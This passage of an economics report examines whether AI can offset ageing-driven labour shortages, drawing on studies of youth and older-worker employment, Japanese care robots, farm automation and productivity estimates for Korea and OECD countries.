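American data show a slightly different pattern. Sanzenbacher (2026), in *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?*, found that workers near retirement are in jobs just as exposed to AI as those of mid-career workers. But his index gives everyone in an occupation the same score and doesn't separate automation from augmentation, so it can't detect a difference between junior and senior accountants, for example.

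### The jobs that AI complements

In *AI and the Future of Work in an Aging Economy*, Carlo Pizzinelli and Marina Mendes Tavares of the International Monetary Fund instead asked in which exposed jobs society would still want a person in charge. Their measure of complementarity is higher for jobs that involve dealing with people, responsibility for mistakes, risks to health and safety, unstructured decisions or long training. It also accounts for the physical setting.

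Legal assistants, lawyers and judges are almost equally exposed to AI, because all three find information, read difficult texts and write. But their complementarity with AI differs greatly. A law firm might let AI do an assistant's routine work unsupervised, but clients want a lawyer to take responsibility for the advice, and few people would accept a verdict from software.

The Pension Research Council's *Artificial Intelligence and Older Workers* finds that, at every level of education, Americans aged 55 and over are more likely than younger people to work in jobs that are highly exposed to AI and highly complementary to it. These are mostly managerial, professional and technical roles. Younger people work more often in jobs that AI could replace or hardly affects. This supports the OECD finding with a different method. Older workers' overall advantage is smaller than these comparisons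 suggest, however, because fewer of them have degrees and graduates hold more of the complementary jobs. Among women, 57% of those aged 25 to 34 have a degree, compared with 47% of those aged 55 to 69. For men, the figures are 47% and 44%.

The measure also depends on what people will accept, which can change. If clients come to trust legal advice from AI alone, lawyers will lose some of their protection.

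Working in a complementary job does not guarantee a benefit either. Pizzinelli and Mendes Tavares say that workers must also have the skills to use AI. A minority will need to develop AI models or work with them at a technical level. Most will probably need only "AI literacy", meaning an understanding of the general principles and the ability to interpret what the software produces in their own field. Short, targeted courses could teach older workers this much more easily than programming.

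Older workers whose jobs do disappear are in a weaker position than younger workers. Between 2010 and 2019, unemployed American men with degrees took just under three months to find work if they were young and about two months longer if they were 55 or over. Older workers also change employer, industry and occupation less often, partly by choice, because many are already at the peak of their careers, but their skills may also be hard to use elsewhere.

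As American manufacturing declined between 1980 and 2000, the share of men born in 1935–44 who worked in it fell by more than 7 percentage points, and the share in lower-paid industries rose by about 9. Men born in 1955–64, who were still studying or had just started work in 1980, moved almost entirely towards better-paid industries. If AI starts to replace experienced workers, an older workforce will find the change harder than a younger one would. André and Schief similarly argue that countries will benefit from AI only if people retrain and change jobs and firms innovate, all of which may happen less in ageing societies.

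### Young workers in American payrolls

Exposure is only a prediction. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examines what has happened since ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, using records from ADP, a large American payroll company. It follows the same firms through June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, and sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure.

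Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. This gap was 15% in July 2025, so it is still growing. There is no sign of mass job losses, since total employment at these firms rose by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations.

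The table compares employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. The last column adjusts for the share of graduates in each occupation.

| Age | Difference in growth, percentage points | After allowing for education |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −17.9 | −9.1 |
| 26–30 | −4.8 | −4.5 |
| 31–34 | −1.4 | −1.5 |
| 35–40 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| 41–49 | +3.1 | 0.0 |
| 50 and over | −0.9 | −2.9 |

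Only the estimates for the youngest group are statistically distinguishable from zero, and the one that allows for education barely is. It is unclear whether allowing for education is better. Exposed jobs employ many graduates, so the smaller estimate, which allows for education, is right if something other than AI has hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that universities teach, allowing for education removes part of AI's effect.

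Employers reduced the number of young workers mainly by hiring fewer of them. The rate at which young people left exposed jobs fell at least as much as in other jobs. Base pay changed little, although the data leave out bonuses and shares.

The study also tested whether the way people use AI matters. The AI company Anthropic classifies conversations with its Claude model by whether the user hands over a task or works on it with the model. In occupations where handing over was one standard deviation more common (a typical difference between occupations), employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less. This link weakened steadily with age. Among workers over 40, employment grew slightly more in occupations with more collaborative use, by about 2 percentage points for those aged 41 to 49.

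Brynjolfsson and colleagues provide the best evidence from actual employment for the idea that experience complements AI. They suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people learn from books, more easily than tacit knowledge, which they learn by doing. Employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, even after adjusting for education. The link between codified knowledge and fewer young workers was not statistically significant after that adjustment.

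### How much of this is due to AI?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and then declined, so some of the fall would have happened anyway. Employment of young people in the most exposed occupations fell about 30 percentage points from its mid-2020 peak, relative to the least exposed ones. Roughly 13 points of that reversed the boom. The other 17 came after November 2022 and took exposed jobs below their pre-pandemic position, which a return to normal can't explain.

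Rising interest rates are another possible explanation, because they went up shortly before ChatGPT appeared, but allowing for each occupation's sensitivity to them hardly changes the result. Remote work is harder to rule out, since jobs that people can do at home are often the ones AI can do. The gap remains in the payroll data after allowing for remote work, but Lambert and Schindler, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that the same allowance greatly weakened the link with AI.

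The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large official survey, with a margin of error that includes zero. The payroll sample overrepresents large firms and exposed jobs. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' summary of their work, attributes part of the difference to a revision of the survey's population weights.

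In France, too, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where AI can do or assist with the work, according to *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues. The post also reports that fewer contracts have ended, and that firms that use AI intensively don't employ significantly more or fewer people than others. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for young people. Junior hiring in office occupations fell by 28%, according to Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026), but AI may not have caused all of that decline.

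Canada is the main counterexample. In *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), Mehdi and Frenette of Statistics Canada found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. Growth was weaker for employees aged 15 to 29 than for those aged 30 to 49, according to Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce*. MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* reports that a newer Statistics Canada study also found little evidence that AI caused the fall in youth hiring.

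*The Weakest Link* (Royer and Tapp, 2026) traces the problem mainly to Canadian teenagers, whose unemployment rate passed 20% by the middle of 2026. Few teenagers do the office work that AI can take over, so their difficulties probably have other causes. But the Bank of Canada found that since 2019 unemployed people have had more trouble getting jobs highly exposed to AI, while workers have lost or left those jobs at close to the same rate as in other occupations. This resembles the American pattern, though the Canadian trend started before generative AI.

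Together, these studies make it likely that AI has reduced the hiring of young people for some office jobs, at least in the United States. They don't support a precise estimate of the reduction or show that AI explains most of the trouble young people have in finding work.

### Older workers leaving exposed jobs

The payroll data show no clear loss of jobs for people over 50, but the total can stay stable even if the mix of people leaving work changes. Sanzenbacher therefore followed individuals, using the monthly survey behind the US unemployment rate to check whether workers aged 55 and over were still working a year later. He left out the worst of the pandemic and compared people before and after ChatGPT's launch, adjusting for differences in education, pay and other characteristics.

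People in jobs more exposed to AI used to have longer careers, because these jobs tend to be well paid and physically easy. Before the launch, workers whose jobs scored 18 points higher on a 100-point exposure scale were 0.55 percentage points less likely to have stopped work a year later. After the launch, this difference shrank by 0.50 percentage points and almost disappeared.

The clearest increase was in unemployment, meaning people without a job who were looking for one. The estimated increase in people who had stopped looking was about as large but not statistically significant because it was too imprecise, and the number who called themselves retired hardly changed. So there is little evidence yet that AI is sending people straight into retirement. It may still lead to early retirement after a delay, because older people take longer to find work, and earlier research by Sanzenbacher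 and others found that people who lose a job often retire early.

Sanzenbacher told AARP, an American organisation for older people, that some workers leave because they don't want to learn AI. But his data don't include people's reasons for leaving, and layoffs would explain a rise in the number looking for work at least as well.

He also used the model to predict what share of older workers in particular jobs would stop working within a year.

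| Job | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Painters | 13.5% | 13.7% |
| Nursing and home health aides | 14.8% | 15.4% |
| Accountants and auditors | 9.9% | 12.1% |
| Computer programmers | 8.7% | 11.1% |

These figures come from applying one estimated effect to each job's exposure score, not from counting people who left. The small increase for nursing aides therefore follows from their low score and isn't separate evidence that care workers are staying. Other changes could distort the estimate. Government cuts to research may have hit exposed jobs for reasons unrelated to AI, while the boom in AI start-ups may be keeping some older specialists in work for now.

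The two American studies conflict less than they seem to. The most exposed fifth of workers score at least 40 points higher than the least exposed fifth. On Sanzenbacher's estimate, that gap raises the annual exit rate by about 1.1 percentage points. Over three and a half years, this would remove about 4% of older workers if none returned and employers didn't replace them. The payroll estimate for people over 50 has a margin of error of nearly 6 points either way, so a loss of this size could easily go undetected.

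### What this means for labour shortages

When AI replaces young office workers, hospitals and farms gain only if some of those people go to work there instead. The payroll data suggest that some young people find work outside exposed jobs. Exposed jobs made up about 57% of employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in November 2022, so an 11% fall in those jobs cut the group's total employment by about 6%. Growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of this, and the total fell by 1.9%. This gives Rees's argument some support, but less exposed jobs include construction as well as care, and the figures don't show that anyone who missed out on an office job took a less exposed one.

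Losing older workers is worse for an ageing economy than losing younger ones. If three accountants retire at 60 instead of 65 and software does their work, the firm produces as much as before, but the economy loses 15 years of work they could have done elsewhere. If they retire because they dislike the software, and their work still needs doing, the firm is also short of staff. In both cases the share of people in work falls.

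Hiring fewer young people also makes an occupation older. Pizzinelli and Mendes Tavares describe this happening during earlier automation in the United States. Between 1980 and 2005, the average age in routine occupations rose faster than in the rest of the economy, while young workers left them in greater numbers. The same could happen in finance, whose workforce Rees describes as young. According to DG Trésor, the French Treasury's economics department, the first layoffs attributable to AI have been mainly in finance and IT, although some firms cite AI to hide other reasons for layoffs.

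In a finance industry with an older workforce, software could replace more of the workers who retire. But if experience makes people productive with AI, firms that stop hiring beginners will eventually run out of experienced staff. This would happen sooner in an ageing country, where many experienced workers are about to retire.

### Could AI make careers longer?

AI could also keep older people in work. Sanzenbacher points out that if AI takes over the dull parts of a job, the job becomes more interesting, and higher productivity can raise pay. Personal computers had this effect on some people. One study found that older workers who used computers stayed in work longer, while another suggests that pressure to learn to use them pushed some into early retirement.

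Jobs that AI complements also have many of the features older workers look for. Pizzinelli and Mendes Tavares found that people in these jobs more often work from home, do less physical work and report fewer health problems than people in jobs with little AI exposure. If AI increases demand for such jobs, more people may want to work past the usual retirement age. Higher pay could encourage people to keep working, but it could also let them afford to stop. These jobs are also more stressful.

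Much depends on whether older workers use AI. In one survey that Sanzenbacher cites, 18% of American workers aged 50 to 64 used generative AI. In another, of senior decision-makers only, 42% of those aged 55 and over did. Both rates were much lower than those for people in their 30s and 40s. Among workers over 55, 28% see AI only as a threat and 18% see it only as an opportunity.

People in jobs exposed to AI still tend to work longer than others. If Sanzenbacher's predicted rates of leaving work held for five years and nobody returned, 56 of every 100 older programmers would still be working, compared with 63 before ChatGPT. Among nursing and home health aides, 43 would still be working, compared with 45 before ChatGPT. Helping aides stay as long as programmers would have a larger effect on the supply of care than AI has yet had on office careers, but it would require machines that make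 physical work easier.

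## Can machines do the work in health care and farming?

Machines already do part of the work in both industries. On farms, they have almost completely taken over some tasks, such as milking. In care, they mostly raise alarms, help with heavy lifting and write records, while people still do nearly all the work that involves touching a patient. Rees's view that these industries have less scope for automation therefore fits hands-on care and fruit picking much better than hospital paperwork and field crops.

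### Care, task by task

The best counts of care robots come from Japan, where the government has subsidised their development since 2013. The government defines a robot as a machine that senses information, uses it to make decisions and acts physically in response. *Robots and labor in the service sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) reports which types of robot 857 Japanese nursing homes had in 2017.

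| Task | What machines do | Nursing homes with such robots, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Watching over residents | Sensors alert staff when someone falls or leaves bed | 14.9% |
| Lifting | Hoists and wearable supports share the load with a carer | 7.7% |
| Washing | Bathing machines do part of the work | 2.9% |
| Company | Robots talk to residents | 2.8% |
| Using the toilet | Robots help a very few residents | 0.5% |
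| Medicine | Devices remind people to take it | – |
| Records and scheduling | Software drafts notes and helps plan visits | – |
| Diagnosis | Software suggests findings and a clinician decides | – |

Sensors are the most common type, probably because a sensor only has to detect a fall and call a carer. If it is wrong, the carer makes an unnecessary trip. A machine that washes people has to touch someone frail who may move suddenly, and a mistake can break a bone. In research that Eggleston and colleagues reviewed, nursing staff likewise welcomed robots for heavy or indirect tasks but worried about robots that bathe, feed or comfort residents. Robots also create work, because staff have to deal with faults and help residents use them.

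AI is most useful for keeping records. Clinicians can use software that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes, and two groups of researchers published randomised trials of it in 2025. Studies of single tasks in many kinds of work often find that AI saves between 20% and 50% of the time, according to the BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026). If a nurse spends two hours of an eight-hour shift on records, saving a third of that time frees a useful 40 minutes, or about 8% of the shift, but leaves the other six hours of work unchanged.

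*Five ways demographics are transforming the world economy* (Romei, 2026) describes robots in the homes of older patients in Shropshire and 11 other local authorities. The robots remind patients to take their medicine, monitor their health and help organise visits. A reminder can replace a visit to someone who only forgets their medicine, but someone who can't open the packet or swallow safely still needs a carer.

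Care robots are less familiar outside Japan. *Conditions and Pathways for Integrating Smart Care Robots Into Long-Term Care Facilities* draws on interviews in five facilities in Sichuan, China, where most of the nursing assistants had no direct or sustained experience of such robots. Taiwan is further along. According to *Adoption and Needs of Smart Care Technologies in Long-Term Care Facilities*, nearly half of its care facilities use "smart care" technology or plan to within a year, but that term also covers software and health monitors.

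### Did robots replace carers in Japan?

In 2017, Japanese nursing homes with robots had 3% to 8% more staff than similar homes without them. This doesn't show that robots increased staffing. Homes that struggle to hire may buy robots for that reason, and well-run homes may find it easier both to hire staff and to buy robots.

Eggleston and colleagues therefore used differences in subsidies between Japan's prefectures, or regional governments. From 2015 some prefectures began to pay part of the cost of a robot, typically half, up to about $1,000. These programmes started at different times and planned to support different numbers of robots. An individual home had little influence over those plans, but they strongly affected whether it bought a robot. The researchers used the planned number of robots per home to predict adoption, much as Acemoglu and Restrepo used past birth rates to predict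 ageing. Prefectures with and without subsidies had similar labour markets before the subsidies began.

With this method, Eggleston and colleagues found that robots led to 28% more care workers, 39% more nurses and 26% more staff in total. Homes with robots were also less likely to report trouble keeping staff. Lifting aids could be one reason, though a limited one, since 14.3% of people who quit care work in a government survey blamed lower back pain.

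All the extra staff were non-regular employees, who have flexible contracts with fewer benefits and often work part-time. The average home had 42 care workers, including about 12 non-regular ones, and robots roughly doubled the number of non-regular workers to 24. If those 24 people each worked half as many hours as the original 12, the home gained no extra hours of care. The study had no data on hours, so this remains possible. In an earlier version of the paper, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka also found that robots reduced the monthly pay of regular nurses, which they considered consistent with lighter work.

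The direction of the staffing result is more believable than its size, because 28% is a very large increase for machines that most homes used for only one or two tasks. Prefectures that planned more robots may also have helped their nursing homes in other ways, although the researchers controlled for subsidies to recruit workers and improve buildings.

Most of these homes were almost full, and robots had no clear effect on their revenue. If 28% more care workers look after the same number of residents, each worker looks after fewer people. Residents may get better care and staff may have an easier job, but the home has not freed any workers to care for the growing number of older people outside it.

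Later surveys give a slightly more hopeful picture. In *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024) found that robots took on a larger share of some tasks and carers moved to "human touch" work. The study used 265 homes that answered surveys in both 2020 and 2022, according to I Advance Senior Care's *New Study Reveals Using Robots in Nursing Homes Correlates with Higher Employee Retention*. The researchers wrote in a summary for the Cato Institute that doubling the number of monitoring robots, from an average of 7.7 per home, was associated with about 1.2 more carers or nurses. Homes with more monitoring and lifting robots also looked after more residents.

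Quality improved in most respects. Pressure ulcers, which develop when people lie too long in one position, decreased by 26% and falls at night by 7%, according to ITIF's *Robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity, revenue, and quality of care* (2024). However, robots that help residents move were associated with more falls. Productivity rose by only 2%, whereas the hypothetical town at the start needed 11.1% more output per worker. These are correlations, so better management could explain some of the gains.

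### A lottery for care robots

A lottery gives a fairer comparison because chance decides which care facilities get subsidies. In 2021, one Japanese prefecture used a lottery to choose 72 of 200 facilities for robot subsidies. *Impact of adopting care robots on labor outcomes in long-term care* compared how staffing changed in the winning and losing facilities.

That year, the number of care workers fell by 1.11 more in the winning facilities than in the others. The margin of error runs from almost no difference to a loss of 2.2 workers. The gap narrowed in 2022 and 2023. Weekly hours rose slightly more in the winning facilities, but the estimate was imprecise. The share of part-time staff fell more there, the opposite of what one would expect from the subsidy study.

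The lottery is better evidence on whether robots replace staff, though it covers a single prefecture. Winners didn't have to buy robots and losers could buy them without help, so the results probably understate the robots' effect. Even so, a loss of about one worker that fades within two years is far from mass replacement, and it also weakens the claim that robots add many jobs. Together the two studies suggest that these machines changed how homes organised their work without greatly reducing the number of staff they needed.

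Japan's care homes remain short of staff after a decade of subsidies for robots. In a survey that began in December 2024, Japan's Welfare and Medical Service Agency (2025) found that 69% of special nursing homes, which provide long-term residential care, didn't have enough workers, and 62% employed foreign staff. The shortage could have been worse without the robots.

Robots are also less common where staff are older. Tosaka, Funada and Goto found that 26.7% of 4,688 Japanese residential care providers had care robots. For each additional year in the average age of a provider's care workers, the odds of having one were 5% lower. If this holds across a wide range of ages, a home whose carers are ten years older on average has about 40% lower odds. The homes that will soon lose the most staff to retirement may therefore be the least prepared to use machines.

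### Farm work, task by task

Farm tasks differ even more than care tasks in how well machines can do them. Many tractors steer themselves by satellite navigation, usually with a driver in the cab. Drones spray crops, especially in East Asia, and robots have milked cows on commercial farms since the 1990s. Weeding robots, which use cameras to tell crops from weeds, work on some vegetable farms but are much less common.

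People still do most soft fruit picking, and robots for the job are largely still being tested. A robot has to find a ripe strawberry behind leaves, pick it without bruising it and work fast enough to justify its cost. Milking is easier to automate because the cow walks into a stall built around the machine, and the job is the same every day of the year.

A robot can be slower than a person and still be cheaper. Suppose a picker earns $20 an hour and picks 20 kilograms in that time, which costs $1 per kilogram. A robot that costs $150 a day and picks 8 kilograms an hour costs $1.88 per kilogram if it works for ten hours. If it can also work through the night, for 20 hours in total, the cost falls to $0.94. But a short picking season leaves few days to spread the purchase cost over.

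Cost is part of the reason agriculture has limited scope for automation. Where wages are low, a machine may cost more than the labour it saves, even if it works well. Most of the world's farm workers live in poorer countries, and many work on small plots where a large machine would go unused for most of the year.

### Why care is a harder problem than farming

Ageing increases the need for care and reduces the number of people who can provide it. If the need rises by 20% and the number of carers falls by 10%, each carer has to do 33% more. An older population doesn't need much more food, so if the number of farm workers also falls by 10%, each has to produce only 11% more to keep output the same.

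A country can also import food or grow crops that need less labour. It can recruit carers from abroad, but tasks such as bathing a nursing home resident have to be done on site. Mistakes also matter more in care. A farmer can accept a robot that bruises one strawberry in 50, but a nursing home could not accept a machine that drops residents at that rate.

Nursing homes also have less freedom to respond to shortages. Japan's government sets the prices of publicly insured care, so a home that raises pay can't charge more to cover the cost. In 2017 care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour, only 7% more than the average minimum wage. Job offers per applicant in care are about twice the national average. In the latest official estimates that Eggleston and colleagues cite, the shortage reaches 570,000 care workers by 2040.

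### Baumol's cost disease

Care tends to become more expensive as other industries automate, even if nothing about care itself changes. The American economist William Baumol explained this in the 1960s, and economists call it Baumol's cost disease.

A simplified example is an economy with 100 workers, 80 in factories and 20 in care. In an hour, a factory worker makes ten goods that sell for $2 each, and a carer provides an hour of care. Both earn $20 an hour, and there are no other costs. Better machines then allow each factory worker to make 20 goods an hour, and factory pay rises to $40. Care homes have to pay $40 as well or their staff will leave. The price of an hour of care doubles from $20 to $40, while goods still cost $2.

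The country can afford this care, because an hour of factory work still pays for an hour of care and everyone can buy more goods than before. But people whose incomes haven't risen will struggle to pay for it, as will governments whose budgets haven't grown.

Ageing adds to the problem by moving workers into the industry that improves more slowly. The table shows the economy's output in one hour, with goods and care valued at their original prices. In the last column, machines help each carer do 25% more.

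| | At the start | Better factories | Better factories, older population | Better factories and care, older population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory workers | 80 | 80 | 70 | 76 |
| Carers | 20 | 20 | 30 | 24 |
| Goods | 800 | 1,600 | 1,400 | 1,520 |
| Hours of care, or equivalent | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 |
| Total output | $2,000 | $3,600 | $3,400 | $3,640 |

Without ageing, output grows by 80%. If the older population needs 50% more care and carers don't become more productive, output grows by 70%. With machines that help carers, it grows by 82%. In this example, a fairly modest improvement in care more than makes up for the output lost by moving workers out of factories.

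It may be hard to make carers 25% more productive without making care worse. The Oxford economist Ian Goldin told Romei that people don't want some services, such as a massage, to go more quickly. A lonely resident doesn't want a carer to rush a conversation either, but probably wouldn't mind if a nurse spent less time typing. Machines that save time on records and checks can therefore raise productivity without taking away what residents value.

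### The weakest link

According to the BIS, Jones and Tonetti (2026) make the related argument that if an economy needs many different tasks that can't easily replace one another, the task that improves most slowly limits total output. Extra medical records, for example, can't make up for a missing nurse.

Consider a clinic that has 100 hours of staff time a day. Each patient needs half an hour of records and half an hour of hands-on care, so the clinic can treat 100 patients. If software makes records s times faster and staff can do both kinds of work, the number of patients is

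patients = 100 ÷ (0.5/s + 0.5)

| Speed of record-keeping | Patients if staff can switch tasks | Patients if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 100 | 100 |
| 2 times faster | 133 | 100 |
| 10 times faster | 182 | 100 |
| Instant | 200 | 100 |

Even perfect software can only double the number of patients the clinic treats, because each one still needs half an hour of care. If the clerks who kept the records can't do the nurses' work, the number of patients stays the same, although the clinic could save money by employing fewer clerks.

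As software improves, progress in hands-on care becomes more valuable. At first, a machine that makes care 10% faster lets the clinic treat about 5% more patients. Once record-keeping is ten times faster, the same machine lets it treat 9% more. Firms therefore have more reason to improve the hard tasks as the easy ones are automated, so productivity in the hard tasks is less likely to stagnate.

How much this limits a whole economy depends on how well people can do without the slow task. Some families will provide care themselves if it becomes expensive, and better treatment may reduce the need for it. But more films or cheaper insurance can't easily replace help with eating or washing. The BIS reports that Trammell and Korinek (2023) believe economies currently depend on tasks that can't replace one another.

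### Could this change by 2035?

The best objection to Rees's view is that an industry with little scope for automation today may have much more in ten years. The robots in the 2017 survey each did one narrow job and predated generative AI. Since then, developers have added AI to safety monitors, aids for people with dementia and systems that organise staff. AI has improved quickly, and better software can make a machine more useful without new hardware.

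Care facilities can also adopt technology quickly. In Nagasaki Prefecture's survey of care technology (2025), 75.3% of the facilities that replied in 2024 had care robots or ICT, up from 41.3% in 2021. These figures include ordinary software, and only about a third of facilities replied, so they are weak evidence about robots alone. Robots seem to have spread more slowly. They were in 26% of nursing homes in 2017 and 26.7% of residential providers in the later surveys that Tosaka and colleagues used, although the two samples cover different types of facility.

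A care home can own technology without changing how it works. In 2024 Japan introduced an extra payment for care providers that organise themselves to raise productivity, but only 16% of the Nagasaki facilities planned to apply for it. Most facilities without technology gave cost as an obstacle or wanted financial help, so cheaper machines could greatly increase adoption.

General-purpose humanoid robots could change care work much more than the machines care homes use now. A home currently needs separate machines to lift residents, help them bathe and watch over them. A robot with hands that could do all three jobs in rooms designed for people would be useful for far more of the day. None of these studies tests such a robot, so they can't show how soon one could safely wash a frail person or what it would cost. That makes them weak evidence about care in 2035, though they are good evidence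 about the machines homes have used so far.

Rees's ranking of industries is likely to hold for the next few years, because hands-on tasks still need people and care homes take time to buy machines and reorganise. It is much less certain to hold in 2035. An ageing country has to plan for both possibilities, because it has vacancies to fill now, before any such robots arrive.

The clearest sign of change would be fewer staff hours per resident in ordinary care homes over several years, without more falls, pressure ulcers or hospital stays. The Japanese studies show that counting workers isn't enough, because part-time work can hide a change in hours. A new lottery that recorded hours, the type of robot and residents' health would be especially informative.

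Japan may provide some of this evidence. Its health ministry (2026) surveyed care providers in late 2025, including some that use technology to qualify for looser staffing rules. The ordinary rule requires one carer or nurse for every three residents, but the average long-term nursing home in the 2017 study had one for every 1.2. Looser rules alone may therefore free few workers, and a fall in actual staffing would be stronger evidence. On fruit farms, the equivalent test is whether growers hire fewer pickers per tonne over a whole season, including the weeks when rain or uneven ripening makes the work hardest.

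## How much of the loss could AI make up, and how do other remedies compare?

In an average rich country, AI could plausibly offset the loss of income per person that ageing will cause over the next three decades. In the countries that are ageing fastest, most estimates leave a gap even if the gains from AI are large. Later retirement and more paid work by women could each add more than the most cautious estimates of AI's contribution, and both are already happening.

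### The main estimates

The OECD published its newest figures in a September 2026 blog post, which Ukraine's National Repository of Academic Texts has summarised. *Transforming the Future* (2025), by Chang, Lee and colleagues from the Bank of Korea and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), estimated both the cost of ageing and the benefit of AI for Korea. IMF head Kristalina Georgieva gave a range for advanced Asian economies in October, according to AsiaOne's *Productivity gains from AI could help offset Asia's ageing population problem* (2026).

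*Harnessing the Synergy of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Human Capital Restructuring* (Lee and McKibbin, 2026) brings together studies by Asian central banks for the SEACEN Centre, which does research and training for those banks. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), which invests mainly in emerging Europe and nearby regions, estimated the cost of ageing there in a November 2025 report. Allwork.Space's *Aging Workforces Are Becoming A Major Drag On Economic Growth* (2025) describes the report's findings.

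| Source | Place and period | Loss from ageing | Gain from AI | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD blog, in the National Repository's summary | Worst-affected OECD countries, coming decades | Up to 0.8 points a year off growth in income per person | Up to 1 point a year for ten years | AI spreads as fast as earlier information technology |
| Bassanini and colleagues | OECD, 2024–60 | 0.4 points a year off growth in output per person | No figure | Output per worker grows as fast as in 2006–19 |
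| Chang and colleagues | Korea, 2023–50 | 16.5% of total output | 4.2% to 12.6% of output | People of each age and sex are as likely to work as today |
| IMF, reported by AsiaOne | Advanced Asia | Nearly 25% of the working population by 2050 in countries such as China, Japan and Korea | 0.5 to 1 point on growth | Adoption is even across the region |
| Korea chapter in Lee and McKibbin | Korea, 2040 | 1.3 points off growth in total output | 0.5 points a year on productivity growth | The gain is itself an assumption |
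| EBRD, reported by Allwork.Space | Emerging Europe, 2024–50 | Almost 0.4 points a year off growth in output per person | No figure | – |

Subtracting the losses from the gains would be misleading, even in the OECD blog's row, because both figures are upper limits and they cover different lengths of time. A country that loses 0.8% a year for 30 years ends up 21% poorer than it would have been. An extra percentage point of growth a year for ten years raises income by only about 10%, so the country would still be 13% worse off.

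Andre and colleagues estimated a similar loss for the worst-affected countries, about 20% over three decades, but just under 8% for the OECD as a whole. In a country with the average loss, ten years of AI gains at the OECD's upper limit would make up the full amount. If AI added half a percentage point a year over the same period, the country would still be about 3% short.

The IMF's figures need a similar conversion. Losing a quarter of all workers by 2050 means losing about 1.2% a year. If labour accounts for about half of output, as Chang and colleagues assume for Korea, this reduces output by roughly 0.6% a year, or more if firms also invest less in response. Georgieva said that countries which capture the gains will "more than offset" the demographic pressure. On this rough calculation, that is true for most of her range if the gains last until 2050, but her lowest figure falls slightly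 short of the loss.

### Why Korea's loss might shrink to 5.9%

Asia Business Daily's *AI Adoption, Which Jobs Become 'Winners'?* reported that AI would reduce Korea's loss from 16.5% of output to 5.9%. Digital Watch's *AI and robotics could offset impact of aging populations in Asia* repeated the figure and credited robots as well as AI, although Chang and colleagues modelled only AI. The 5.9% figure matches only the best of their three scenarios.

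AI takes over some jobs in all three scenarios, which differ in whether it also helps people in other jobs, raises productivity in every job, or does both.

| What AI does besides taking over jobs | Gain in output from AI | Loss that remains in 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Raises productivity in all jobs | 4.2% | 13.0% |
| Helps people in other jobs | 8.4% | 9.5% |
| Both | 12.6% | 6.0% |

The last column combines each gain with the 16.5% loss. The best case comes to 6.0% instead of 5.9%, probably because the published figures are rounded. Spread evenly from 2023 to 2050, the gain in the best case adds only 0.44 percentage points a year to growth, slightly less than the bottom of Georgieva's range.

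Chang and colleagues estimated the loss from the United Nations' population projections, assuming that people of each age and sex would be as likely to work as they are now. They allowed for older people working part-time more often. They then converted the fall in labour into a fall in output using workers' share of national income, 51.7%. Korea's 16.5% loss of output therefore implies a loss of roughly 30% of its labour.

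All these percentages exclude ordinary productivity growth, so Korea's economy could still be larger in 2050 than it is today. They also refer to total output, which is hard to maintain when the population is shrinking. If Korea had 10% fewer people in 2050, the best scenario would raise output per person by more than 4%, and the worst would lower it by about 3%.

### How economists build such an estimate

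Many estimates of AI's effect on productivity multiply three numbers:

gain = share of tasks exposed to AI × share of those tasks where firms adopt it × cost saving per task

Each task is weighted by its share of the economy's costs. Suppose AI could do or help with 40% of tasks, firms adopt it for half of those within ten years, and it cuts the cost of each by 25%. The economy can then produce the same output for 5% less, which adds about half a percentage point to annual productivity growth over the decade.

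| Inputs | Gain after ten years | Gain per year, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 5% | 0.49 |
| One input halved | 2.5% | 0.25 |
| Two inputs halved | 1.25% | 0.12 |
| All three halved | 0.6% | 0.06 |

Halving any one input halves the result, so modest disagreements about each input compound. The BIS bulletin *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies* (Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2026) compares published estimates. Daron Acemoglu's is among the lowest, at 0.07% a year, while three others lie between 0.3 and 0.9 percentage points. The highest is about 13 times the lowest, but two researchers could end up that far apart by differing by a factor of only 2.3 on each input.

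Estimates can easily differ by this much because exposure, adoption and productivity gains are all uncertain. Chang and colleagues classify about half of Korean jobs as highly exposed to AI, but exposure is a matter of judgement. They also report that 4.3% of Korean firms in an official survey used AI in 2022, while Kim, Oh and Suh (2025) found in *Rapid Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Its Productivity Effects* that 63.5% of Korean workers used generative AI. The second survey is newer and includes private use, and one person trying a chatbot is very different from a firm reorganising its work. Gambacorta and colleagues report that studies of single tasks find productivity gains of between 10% and 65%.

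The inputs also affect one another. Firms adopt AI first where it saves most, so the average saving may fall as adoption spreads. But if AI gets better or cheaper, all three inputs rise together, so an old estimate can be much too low.

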